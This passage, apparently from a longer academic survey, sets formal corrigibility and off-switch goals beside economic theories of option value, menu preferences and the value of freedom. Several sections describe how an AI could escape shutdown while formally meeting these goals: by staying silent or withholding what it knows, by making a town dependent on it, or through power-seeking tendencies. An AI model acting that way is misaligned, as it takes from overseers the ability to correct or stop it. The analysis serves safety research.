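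The reward term for the off switch is a modal reward in Skalse and Abate's sense. It penalises any change in the probability that the agent would end up off if it waited and the human then said "off". Nayebi's single-step version has two problems.

- He defines the "off" states to include every state that follows when the agent waits and the human says "off". A broken switch also leads to such a state, so by this definition every switch works and the penalty is always 0. Counting only the states that follow when the agent switches itself off would be a simple repair.
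- Like attainable utility preservation, it also penalises improvements, so an agent would lose points for mending a broken switch, although Soares and colleagues want it to make such repairs.

Nayebi also proves that the guarantee weakens gradually if the agent learns the terms imperfectly. With the weights above and errors of 0.01 in the learned utility and 0.01 in planning, the probability of a failure in one step is at most about 8 per cent. The true probability may be far lower, but this bound is too high for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

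Checking an agent for corrigibility can be harder still. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops running, which no algorithm can solve in general. Roughly, an agent could run a program and misbehave only if that program stops, so an algorithm that could always predict misbehaviour would solve the halting problem. With a fixed time limit, a randomised algorithm can do the check in polynomial time, but this can't establish AG ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off, because the person might lose the ability to switch the agent off just after the limit. Neither result conflicts with the efficient algorithms for ATL, because those need a finite model of the agent, and an arbitrary program may have unlimited memory.

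### People who could stop the machine but won't

A working switch is of little use to people who get false reports about what the machine is doing, or who depend on it so much that stopping it would be a disaster. AG ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F off can be true in both cases. Requiring that people know how to stop the machine, which Belardinelli and colleagues call subjective ability, doesn't help, because they may still not know when to stop it.

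Carey and Everitt designed vigilance to deal with deception, and caution to deal with dependence. They think a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information. But vigilance depends on the average outcome given what the human can observe. Suppose the AI is considering the action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and it knows which value the action will have but says nothing. Letting it act is worth 4 on average and stopping it is worth 0, so a human who lets it act is vigilant by definition. If the AI had reported what it knew, the human would have stopped it one time in five, and the average would have been 8.

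Nayebi's truthfulness term doesn't close this gap. It gives an agent the maximum score if every message the agent sends is true, which holds even if the agent sends none. As with the covered button, the agent meets the requirement because nothing happens that could violate it. A designer would have to require the AI to volunteer relevant facts, which means deciding which facts are relevant.

Caution is also an average. Suppose an AI runs a town's water pumps. Stopping it would leave the town better off by 1 in nine weeks out of ten, but worse off by 5 in the tenth, when there is a drought. The average benefit is 0.4, so the AI counts as cautious, even though nobody would dare to stop it in a drought. A stricter goal is AG ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F(off ∧ acceptable), which requires that people can always stop the AI with a result they find acceptable. The AI running the pumps fails this goal unless the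 town has another way to get water in a drought.

F off also sets no deadline, so a goal that uses it can hold even if people can stop the machine only after it has done damage. The goal AG(¬harm → ⟨⟨person⟩⟩(¬harm U off)), where U means "until", requires that whenever no harm has happened yet, people can stop the machine before any does. It fails if the machine can cause harm in the time it takes to press the button.

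These stricter goals depend on what counts as acceptable or harmful. Carey and Everitt's definitions of vigilance and caution have a similar difficulty, because they refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could simply build an AI to maximise it. Labelling what is acceptable or harmful requires less. For example, a town can say which water levels are safe without writing down everything its people value.

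## Flexibility and option value in economics

A town that wants to be able to stop its pumps in a drought has to pay for another source of water. None of the goals discussed so far measure how much that option is worth. Economists began to work out the value of such options in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on land that nobody could restore afterwards.

### Draining a marsh

Suppose a town owns a marsh and decides in each of two periods whether to drain it for building. Drained land is worth 6 per period to the town and can never become a marsh again. The intact marsh is worth 5 in the first period and either 0 or 10 in the second, with equal chance, depending on how much people care about it by then. The town learns which value it will be before its second decision, and can still drain the marsh then and get 6.

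1. If the town drains the marsh now, it gets 6 + 6 = 12.
2. Suppose it keeps the marsh but never gets the news. The marsh would pay 5 on average in the second period, so the town would drain it then and get 5 + 6 = 11 in total.
3. If it keeps the marsh and gets the news, it preserves the marsh when it is worth 10 and drains it when it is worth 0. The second period then pays ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 on average, and the total is 13.

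Draining the marsh is worth 12. A planner who ignores the news values keeping it at 11 and will drain it, while a planner who allows for the news values keeping it at 13 and will keep it. The difference of 2 is the *quasi-option value* of keeping the marsh. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

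In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the marsh example, replacing "0 or 10" with 5 gives the figure of 11 and leads to the wrong decision.

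According to the OECD, the usual cost-benefit rule needs this correction when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Keeping the marsh is worth only 11 if the town has no chance to learn, or if the marsh is certain to pay 5. If the town could restore the marsh for free, draining it at once would be worth 6 + 8 = 14, so the town should do that.

Quasi-option value also depends on the town having some chance of using the option. If the marsh could never yield more than 6 in the second period, no news would give the town a reason to keep it, and the quasi-option value would be 0.

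Without the news the town would drain the marsh and get 12, and with it the town gets 13, so the town should pay at most 1 for the news, not 2. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision, although a bound relates the two. He adds that some of his conclusions change if the town can drain any share of the marsh instead of all or nothing.

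### When learning favours acting now

If a town can drain either all of its marsh or none of it, the prospect of learning more never makes draining more attractive compared with waiting. News can help the town only if it has kept the marsh, because a town that has drained its marsh has no decisions left.

This assumes that the news arrives whatever the town does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Suppose instead that people discover how much they care about the marsh only when they see part of it drained. Keeping all of it then teaches the town nothing and is worth 11. Draining a tenth of it has these payments:

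1. The first period pays 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1.
2. The second pays 9.6 if the rest of the marsh turns out to be worth keeping, and 6 if the town then drains it, or 7.8 on average.
3. The total is 12.9, more than the town gets by draining everything or nothing.

Here the best way to learn is to take a small irreversible step. The robot in the one-way house also had to act to learn, but it could only enter the vault completely or not at all.

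Expecting to learn more can be a reason to use up more of a resource now, even when using it doesn't affect what is learned. Suppose a town has 15 units of water. One of the next two months will be dry, and the fields will need 5 units at the start of that month. Without a forecast, the town must save 5 units for each month, so it can use only 5 now. If it knows that a forecast will arrive before the first month, it needs to save only 5 units in total and can use 10 now.

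The town's needs are rigid, so extra water now can't make up for a shortage later. This example fits a general result in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the tendency of learning to favour caution fails if people are unwilling enough to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The tendency does hold if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility, and the paper argues that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

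### Investments that can wait

Firms face the same problem when they decide whether to build. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investments can be delayed but are largely irreversible, because the firm can't get its money back. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), he and Avinash Dixit treat the opportunity to make such an investment as an option. *Beyond Puts and Calls* explains that a firm that invests today gives up the option to wait, and should count the value of that option as a cost.

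Suppose a factory costs 100 to build. In a year it will become clear whether the factory is worth 150 or 70, with equal chance. Its average value is 110, so building now has a net present value of 10, and the textbook rule is to build. A firm that waits will build only in the good case, gaining 50 half the time, or 25 on average. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that is worth about 22.7 today. Waiting is therefore better than building now, even though building now is profitable.

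For building now to be at least as good as waiting, the average value has to be high enough. If the factory's value is x + 40 or x − 40, the condition is

x − 100 ≥ ½ (x − 60) / 1.1

which means that x must be at least about 133. A wider spread raises the threshold. If the value is x + 60 or x − 60, x must be at least 150. This fits Pindyck's observation that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk.

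The choice between building now and waiting depends mainly on how bad the bad outcome is. If the good outcome rises from 150 to 170, the value of building now rises by 10 and the value of waiting by about 9, so the comparison hardly changes. If the bad outcome falls from 70 to 50, the value of building now falls by 10 and the value of waiting stays the same, because a firm that waits never builds in the bad case. The general rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is to invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

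The two literatures use similar names for different numbers, which the OECD calls confusing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how they are related. For the marsh, an investment analyst would compare 13, the value of being free to wait, with 12, the value of the best plan if the town had to make a permanent decision today. The option to wait is then worth 1, which is the quasi-option value of 2 minus the 1 that the town would lose by waiting without learning anything.

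### Choosing a menu

Keeping the marsh leaves the town two options in the second period, while draining it leaves one. The uncertainty in this example is about the marsh, but Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who are unsure what they will want in the future, and asked what we can infer about them from the sets of options they choose.

Suppose someone has to choose a restaurant today for a dinner several months away. Each restaurant has a *menu*, which is a set of meals, and the person will pick one meal from it on the night. Kreps's theorem is about how the person ranks menus today. It requires three things of the ranking:

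1. The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
3. If adding some meals to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either.

Kreps proved that a ranking of menus from a finite list of meals meets these conditions exactly when some set of future tastes S and some utilities U give each menu x the value

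V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

where the maximum is over the meals b on the menu and the sum is over the tastes s in S. The person ranks menus as if one of these tastes will turn up by dinner time and they will then pick the meal that suits it best.

For example, suppose there are two meals and two tastes:

| | First taste | Second taste | Value of a menu with only this meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 1 | 4 |
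| Stew | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A menu with both meals is worth 3 + 2 = 5, because the person will choose fish if the first taste turns up and stew if the second does. Someone certain of their future taste would value this menu only as much as the better meal alone. So a person who strictly prefers the longer menu to each of the shorter ones is uncertain about their future taste.

Any such formula meets the second and third conditions. Adding meals can't lower the maximum for any taste, so it can't lower the total. If the total doesn't change, then no maximum has changed, so for each taste the old menu already contained a meal at least as good as the new ones. Any larger menu that includes the old one also contains that meal, so adding the new meals to it doesn't change its total either.

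To prove the converse, we must construct tastes from the ranking. One way is to first add to each menu every meal that would not change the menu's rank. For each extended menu A, we then define a taste that gives utility 1 to every meal outside A and 0 to every meal in it. If one extended menu strictly contains another, the larger one does at least as well under every taste and better under at least one. Some increasing function of these utilities therefore reproduces the ranking. Kreps showed that a plain sum is always enough if we choose the tastes suitably. Nehring (1999), who found a simple proof of the theorem, also used tastes that sort options into two classes.

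In Kreps's formula, a meal adds nothing to a menu's value if the person would never choose it from that menu. Suppose soup has a utility of 2 in the first taste and 1 in the second. Adding it to the full menu leaves the value at 5, because fish is better in the first taste and stew in the second. Adding it to a menu that has only stew raises the value from 3 to 4, because the person would order soup if the first taste turned up. So an option's worth depends on what else is available. Kreps's conditions exclude someone who likes having soup on the menu but would never order it.

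### Which tastes, and how likely

The tastes in Kreps's theorem might seem to tell us what the person thinks could happen, but many different sets of tastes can produce the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who ranks menus of three meals only by their length. The following two explanations both fit. In each one, the three numbers are the utilities of the first, second and third meal:

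- *Favourites*: the tastes are (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Menus with one, two and three meals are worth 4, 5 and 6.
- *Full rankings*: the tastes are (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The same menus are worth 3, 5 and 6.

Under the first explanation, the person is always indifferent between two of the meals, and under the second they never are. No choice among these menus can show which explanation is correct.

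Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by letting menus include lotteries, such as an equal chance of the first or second meal. Suppose a menu has the first meal and an equal lottery between the second and third, and we add an equal lottery between the first and second. With favourites, both menus are worth 5, because for every taste something on the original menu is at least as good as the new lottery. With full rankings, the new lottery is the best item for the taste (1, 2, 0), and the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. We can therefore tell which explanation is right by checking whether the person values the addition.

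They prove that if each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility and there are finitely many tastes, the set of tastes is unique. The main condition is that the person doesn't care whether they can randomise among the items on a menu. For someone who never minds a longer menu, this set of tastes is also the smallest that can explain the ranking. These results define what it means for one person to be more uncertain than another. If one person cares about an addition to a menu whenever another does, the first person's set of tastes contains the second's.

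Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) explained in a correction that two of the paper's theorems about when such formulas exist need stronger assumptions. One counterexample, from Jacob Sagi, multiplies the best utilities for two tastes instead of adding them. If everything on a menu is worth 0 under the first taste, improving the menu for the second leaves the product unchanged, although a real increase in flexibility ought to count. The theorem about sums still holds for anyone who never minds having more options.

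Even with lotteries, the ranking of menus doesn't reveal how likely each taste is. Doubling a taste's utilities and halving its probability leaves every menu's value the same, so someone who strongly wants fish on rare occasions can rank menus exactly like someone who often wants it a little. Ahn and Sarver show that we can separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is by also observing what the person later chooses from the menu. Their method can also detect people who overlook some of their own future tastes. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the menu may depend on an observable state, such as the weather, which also affects how likely each taste is.

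### When fewer options are better

Many people would pay to have an option removed. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by noon. This person prefers a menu with only the vegetarian dish to one with both, which violates Kreps's second condition.

In place of that condition, Gul and Pesendorfer assume that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Together with standard assumptions about lotteries, this gives each menu the value

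U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the menu. The function u measures how good an option is when there is no temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. For example, let u be 5 for the vegetarian dish and 1 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 and 3.

- A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5.
- A menu with only the hamburger is worth 1 + 3 − 3 = 1.
- On a menu with both, the person chooses the vegetarian dish, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 3. The menu is worth 5 − 3 = 2, because resisting the hamburger costs 3.

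If the temptation of the hamburger rises from 3 to 6, the person gives in, and the menu with both is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

In Kreps's theory, an option that the person never chooses doesn't change the menu's value. Here it lowers the value from 5 to 2, although the person eats the same lunch either way. A record of what this person eats doesn't show that they would pay to go to a vegetarian restaurant.

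An older approach, begun by Robert Strotz in 1955, explains such behaviour by a conflict between a person's earlier and later selves. On that view, removing the hamburger helps one self and may harm the other, so it isn't clearly an improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has one consistent set of preferences and is clearly better off without the hamburger.

Their assumption excludes some kinds of temptation. Dekel and colleagues give the example of two menus that each pair a healthy snack with another snack, one sweet and the other salty. Someone who might crave either could find a menu of all three snacks worse than both pairs. To allow for this, Dekel and colleagues drop the condition that longer menus are never worse and let some tastes count against a menu. Tastes with positive weights produce a wish for flexibility, and those with negative weights produce a wish for commitment. In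 these terms, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has one taste of each kind. Under the axioms that give a weighted sum, the lotteries also determine which tastes count positively and which negatively.

Commitment has uses besides avoiding temptation. Dekel and colleagues mention saving the effort of comparing many options, as well as strategic reasons. For instance, a seller who can't lower the price may sell for more, because the buyer has no reason to hold out.

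### Menus as nodes in a tree

A menu corresponds to a point in a decision tree, and its items are the branches from that point, so someone who ranks menus is ranking trees. If we ranked only the runs, such as fish above stew, we would have to value each menu by its best meal. The flexible diner instead values a menu of two meals at 5 when the better meal alone is worth 4, and the tempted diner values such a menu at 2 when the better meal alone is worth 5.

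The same holds for the two junctions if the north road has the utilities of fish and the south road those of stew. At the open junction, the driver has a menu of both roads, worth 5. At the closed junction, the driver has only the north road, worth 4, or only the south road, worth 3, which averages 3.5 if the two are equally likely. The traces are the same, but the driver should be willing to give up as much as 1.5 in utility to be at the open junction.

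In menu theory, the person choosing from a menu decides which of its options is taken. Anything that person doesn't control, including what the road crew does, has to be represented as a lottery. Menu theory therefore distinguishes a player's own moves from other people's, as ATL does, but it needs probabilities for other people's moves.

It does not distinguish between the two models of the timing pair, because steering is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of safety in both. Dekel and colleagues and Gul and Pesendorfer assume that people don't care when a lottery is resolved, as long as the timing doesn't affect what they can choose, so both crews have the same menu.

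Inspecting the cable, which is useful only in the early model, gives that crew four plans instead of two, because the crew can decide separately what to do if the cable is sound and if it is broken. If safety is worth 10, waiting for a tow 4 and running aground 0, the best plan without an inspection is to steer, which is worth 9. With an inspection, the crew steers if the cable is sound and waits if it is broken, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. With news, the town with the marsh can likewise keep the marsh if it is worth 10 and drain it otherwise. That plan is worth 8 in the second period, while the best plan without news is worth 6.

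Longer trees require menus whose items lead to further menus. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to such problems, such as deciding how much to spend and save, where each choice determines what will be affordable later. A Bellman equation gives the value of a menu by adding the value of the next menu to the immediate benefit.

We can write each point of a finite tree as a set that contains, for each branch, its label and the set for the point it leads to. Two trees then give the same set exactly when they are bisimilar. So menus, like bisimulation, ignore duplicates such as a second, identical shutdown valve.

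## Whether an expected-utility agent can value options for their own sake

Kreps's diner pays for a longer menu because one of the extra meals may turn out to be the best one that night. A diner who is certain to order fish has no such reason to pay for a menu that also offers stew. Some people would still want the stew to be available, just as a hiker may want to be able to turn back on a walk they are sure to finish. A short argument suggests that an expected-utility maximiser can't share this wish.

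### An option that nobody uses

Suppose that a utility function U gives a number to each complete run, and that the agent ranks its plans by expected utility.

1. In a decision tree, a plan makes each run r happen with some probability P(r). The plan is worth Σ P(r)U(r), and the tree is worth as much as its best plan.
2. Suppose that the best plan never takes a certain branch. Cutting off this branch leaves the probabilities P(r) as they were, so the plan is worth the same as before.
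3. Cutting off a branch doesn't create any new plans, so nothing else can now be better.
4. The tree is therefore worth the same with or without the branch, and the agent won't give up anything to keep it.

For example, suppose a driver is certain to go north. If the road crew closes the south road, the run is still "home, fork, north", so its utility doesn't change. This holds for any U that is a function of the run. The driver has a reason to avoid the closed junction only because the crew sometimes closes the north road there. The robot in the one-way house had the same problem with rewards.

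Decision theorists call the underlying idea *consequentialism*, which *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes as evaluating an act solely by the consequences it may induce. Peter Hammond based a theory of choice in decision trees on this idea in 1988. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, refines the theory. Roughly, he requires that what an agent chooses depend only on which consequences a tree makes available, and that the agent treat what is left of a tree as a tree in its own right. From these requirements we can derive the *independence axiom*, which is the core of expected utility theory:

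1. In the first tree, chance moves first. With probability ½ the agent gets z, and otherwise it chooses between x and y.
2. In the second tree, the agent moves first and chooses between two lotteries, "x or z" and "y or z", each with equal chances.
3. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so the agent must choose in the same way in both.
4. When the agent gets to choose in the first tree, what is left offers only x and y. The agent must choose as if z had never been possible.
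5. The agent therefore prefers "x or z" to "y or z" exactly when it prefers x to y.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects step 4. He imagines a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another, since his mother has shown that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. A mother who considered only the remaining decision tree would agree every time and never hand over the treat. Machina's mother refuses because Benjamin has had his chance, which means she cares about something that could have happened but didn't.

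A common objection to such preferences is that they lead agents into sequences of choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that this doesn't show the choices to be irrational if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among its ends. If the mother's ends include a fair toss, she hasn't failed to achieve them.

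### Reasons that come from other goals

An expected-utility agent can still have strong reasons to keep options open, because most goals are easier to achieve with more options. Suppose a robot can go left, down a corridor to room A, or right, down an equally long corridor to rooms B and C. It stays permanently in whichever room it enters, and only the rooms carry rewards. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. The highest reward is in A in two cases and in B or C in four, so the best policy goes right in four of the six. With k rooms on the right, it goes right in a fraction k/(k + 1) of cases.

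Alexander Turner and colleagues generalise this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the POWER of a state as the average, over a chosen distribution of reward functions, of the best value an agent can achieve from there, with adjustments for the discount factor and for the reward of the state itself. One of their results is that if the options at state s include a copy of the options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ under most distributions, for every discount factor from 0 to 1. Three of these words have technical meanings:

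- An *option* is the outcome of following one policy, described by how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less.
- A *copy* comes from relabelling the states. Only those options at s′ that are uniquely best for some reward function need a copy at s.
- *Most* means that if we take any distribution and list all the versions of it that we get by reshuffling which state has which reward, the inequality holds for at least half of them.

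In the example, swapping A and B turns the option on the left into one of those on the right, so the condition holds. The condition fails if the robot can enter A immediately but must cross a hall to reach B or C. With a discount factor below 1, no relabelling of states then makes the visits match, and an impatient robot may well prefer A.

The reshuffling is also a weak guide to the goals of any particular agent. If a designer wants the robot in A, they will choose one of the two arrangements that send it left. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish as strong a claim as a common argument for existential risk from AI needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but notes that we can't always rank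 an agent's options by power without knowing a good deal about its goals. For example, we can't say whether a key to the library and the archive gives more power than a key to the kitchen and the cellar until we know what the holder wants. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't give the robot a lasting reason to keep its options open. Once the robot knows that B is the best room, it loses nothing by closing C.

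### Fasting, locked rooms and the number of options

The case for valuing options in themselves has to rest on options that a person knows they won't use. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of two people who eat nothing for a week, one because there is no food and the other in order to fast. Fasting means going without food when one could eat, so removing the food from the second person's house would change what they are doing, even though they would not have eaten any of it.

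One could reply that the two weeks are different runs, because the second person walks past a full larder every day. John Locke described a case that avoids this reply. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a friend he longs to see, and locks the door. He wakes up, enjoys the company and never tries to leave. Locke thought the man stays willingly but isn't free to go. Nothing the man does or feels would be different if the door were unlocked. Anyone who thinks he is still missing something of value can't assign utility only to what happens in the room. Others will say he has lost nothing, and the example by itself can't settle the disagreement.

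The philosopher Ian Carter calls the value of freedom *non-specific* if it doesn't reduce to the value of the particular things that people are free to do. One reason for believing in such value is that we don't know which options will turn out to matter, so it is good to have many. This reason is still instrumental, and Kreps's sum over future tastes captures much of it. It doesn't apply to Locke's man, who wants to stay, so the option to leave would have value for him only if freedom is valuable in itself.

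If freedom itself is valuable, we need to be able to say which of two menus offers more of it. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides, describes the usual approach of ranking sets of options by how much freedom of opportunity they provide and then deriving the ranking from axioms. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
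3. If an option is on neither of two menus, adding it to both doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that a ranking with these properties must order menus by their number of options alone. Two menus that differ in a single item, such as {x, z} and {y, z}, tie because {x} and {y} tie by the first axiom, and adding z to both preserves the tie by the third. We can turn any menu into any other of the same length by exchanging one item at a time, so all menus of the same length tie. A longer menu always offers more freedom, because {x, y} beats {x} by the second axiom, and adding the same options to both preserves this by the third. By this measure, the open fork offers more freedom than either fork at the closed junction, even to a driver who is certain to go north.

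Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle naive. The third axiom is the most doubtful. Suppose one driver can take only the south road and another can take only the left lane of the north road. They have the same freedom. If we open the right lane of the north road to both, the third axiom says that the first driver, who can now choose between two roads, has no more freedom than the second, who can choose only between two lanes of the same road. Sen objected to the first axiom because it ignores whether an option is any good. Under the counting principle, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

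Economists have tried to repair the measure by counting only options that a reasonable person might choose, or by comparing how wide a range the options cover. Both repairs bring back judgements about what people want. Both also take the set of options as given, and Ryan notes that this ignores "negative freedoms", which concern interference by others.

### Paying to keep a choice

Experiments can show whether people value having a choice, though this is difficult to separate from the choice's usefulness. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a two-part experiment. In the first part, a participant can choose a project and the effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to a second person. The participant states the minimum effort they would require from the second person before handing over the decisions. At that minimum, keeping control and giving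 it up are equally attractive to the participant, and each amounts to a lottery over sums of money. In the second part, the same participant states how much money each lottery is worth to them, with no mention of control.

If people cared only about the money, they would put the same price on the lotteries from keeping control and from handing it over. The lotteries from handing over control were worth about 17 per cent more on average, so participants gave up that much to stay in charge. Most valued the right to decide beyond its usefulness. A later experiment with 210 participants used the same method to compare individuals with teams and found no overall difference in how much they valued the right.

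Owens, Grossman and Fackler found a similar premium in the same year with a simpler task. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own estimates of who would be right, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56 per cent of cases, but they did so in 65 per cent. They gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets.

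Neither result shows that people value options they never use, because the participants who kept control chose a project and those who bet on themselves answered a question. A log of who made each decision would already distinguish these runs from the others, so the argument about unused branches doesn't apply. People might also be paying to avoid depending on someone else. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* investigates the source of this premium with evidence from France and Japan.

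An experiment that Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published in 2004 is closer to the case of unused options. Participants had a limited number of clicks to spend in a computer game with three doors. Each click inside a room earned a small random amount, and moving to another room used up a click. In one version, a door shrank while the player was elsewhere and eventually disappeared. These players kept leaving good rooms to stop doors from disappearing, even doors that seemed of little interest, and they earned less. Ariely later put the loss at about 15 per cent. Neither information about what the rooms paid nor experience with the game stopped them.

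In Shin and Ariely's last experiment, the motive seemed to be an aversion to losing a door rather than a wish for flexibility, even though the behavior looks like a taste for open options. Someone averse to losing a door might not mind if it had never existed, but someone who values being able to turn back would.

### Putting the options into the outcome

An expected-utility agent can have such a preference if its outcomes include the options that were available. Suppose going north is worth 4 to the driver, and having both roads open is worth 1 more. Then "north, with the south road open" is worth 5, and "north, with the south road closed" is worth 4. The driver goes north either way but will give up as much as 1 unit of utility to keep the south road open, and as much as ½ for an even chance of keeping it open. The argument about unused branches no longer applies, because cutting off the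 south road now changes the outcome. Such a utility function resembles a modal reward, since it depends on what the model makes possible.

The philosopher John Broome defended this approach for feelings of regret and for fairness. It risks making expected utility theory empty. Whatever a person picks from each menu, we can give the outcome "x, chosen from this menu" a utility of 1 if the person picks x there and 0 if they don't. The person then maximises utility, even if they choose fish over stew, stew over soup and soup over fish. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule keeps the theory from being empty, but it allows "with the south road open" to distinguish outcomes only if it can be rational to care about a road one won't take, which is the question in dispute.

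A less controversial restriction is to fix the form of the extra value. If a menu adds the same value to each of its items, as it does for the driver, it can't affect which item the person picks. Circular choices don't fit this form, so the theory still rules something out. Sen's fasting person doesn't fit it either, because the presence of food adds value only to not eating. A designer who wants to allow for such cases has to specify which options add value to which acts.

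Redescribing outcomes also conflicts with a technical assumption. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, any outcome can be paired with any state of the world, so there must be an act that leads to "north, with the south road open" in every state, including those in which the south road is closed. Hammond's theory has the same problem because it covers all finite decision trees, including one whose only branch ends in "north, after a choice of two roads". Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by assigning desirability to propositions, which doesn't require such impossible acts.

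Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, build on Jeffrey's theory. They object that labelling an outcome "fair" doesn't explain what makes it fair, so they include the explanation in the description of the outcome. They define a possibility as a list of worlds that contains the actual world and, for each supposition of interest, the world that would be actual if the supposition were true. They assign probabilities and utilities to these lists, and the desirability of a proposition is the probability-weighted average utility of its lists.

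Their main example has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright. No utilities for "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" can produce this preference, because an average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages. Utilities that also depend on what would have happened can produce it. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. This has utility 1 if Ann would have got the kidney on tails, and 0 if Bob would have got it anyway. Ann's getting the kidney on tails is valued in the same way. The toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0. In the driver's case, similarly, "north, and would have reached the south if the driver had turned south" can be worth more than "north, and would have met a barrier".

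An option that a person doesn't take can also make an outcome worse. Many people prefer a certain £2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of £2,500, a 66 per cent chance of £2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33 per cent chance of £2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of £2,400. An expected-utility agent can't have both preferences if its utilities depend only on money. Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preferences by regret, since winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain.

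They call the assumption that only the actual world matters *ethical actualism*, and they prove that no one whose preferences violate it maximises expected utility as they define it. So the driver who cares about the unused road isn't an expected-utility agent by their definition, though Jeffrey's theory still covers the driver. They think expected utility theory is too demanding. It also requires that what would happen under one supposition be independent of what would happen under another, but if a prize is in one of two boxes, learning that the other box would have won tells you that yours will lose. Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, argues further that the desirability of a counterfactual doesn't reduce to that of factual propositions.

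### Moving to a new model

Suppose the driver who values the open south road switches from the model with the open junction to the one with the closed junction. A table of old outcomes, translated by matching logs, would fail as the plant operator's table did, because it would still assign 5 to every trip north. The driver has to keep the description "the south road is open" and work out where it is true in the new model.

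The counterfactual version makes this easier because its utilities can attach to pairs of observable results. In any model, the pair "north, would have reached the south" is worth 5 and the pair "north, would have got no further than the fork" is worth 4. A new model changes only how probable each pair is. At the closed junction, a trip north always belongs to the second pair, so the driver finds out that the extra value is gone. But the new model has to supply the counterfactuals. Bradley and Stefánsson represent these with a function that selects, for each world and each supposition, the worlds that could be actual if the supposition were true. Logs of trips that went north don't determine this function.

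The timing pair is harder. Bradley and Stefánsson mostly use a simple version of the theory, in which each supposition picks out exactly one world. So for a crew that only waited, either steering would have saved the ship or it would not have. The probability that steering would have saved it is 0.9 in both models. A crew that values having had a way out therefore gives both models the same value, even though AG(risky → EF safe) is true only of the late model. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a more general version, in which a supposition could leave several outcomes open. A utility function could then reward the crew because steering might have saved the ship, whether or not it would have.
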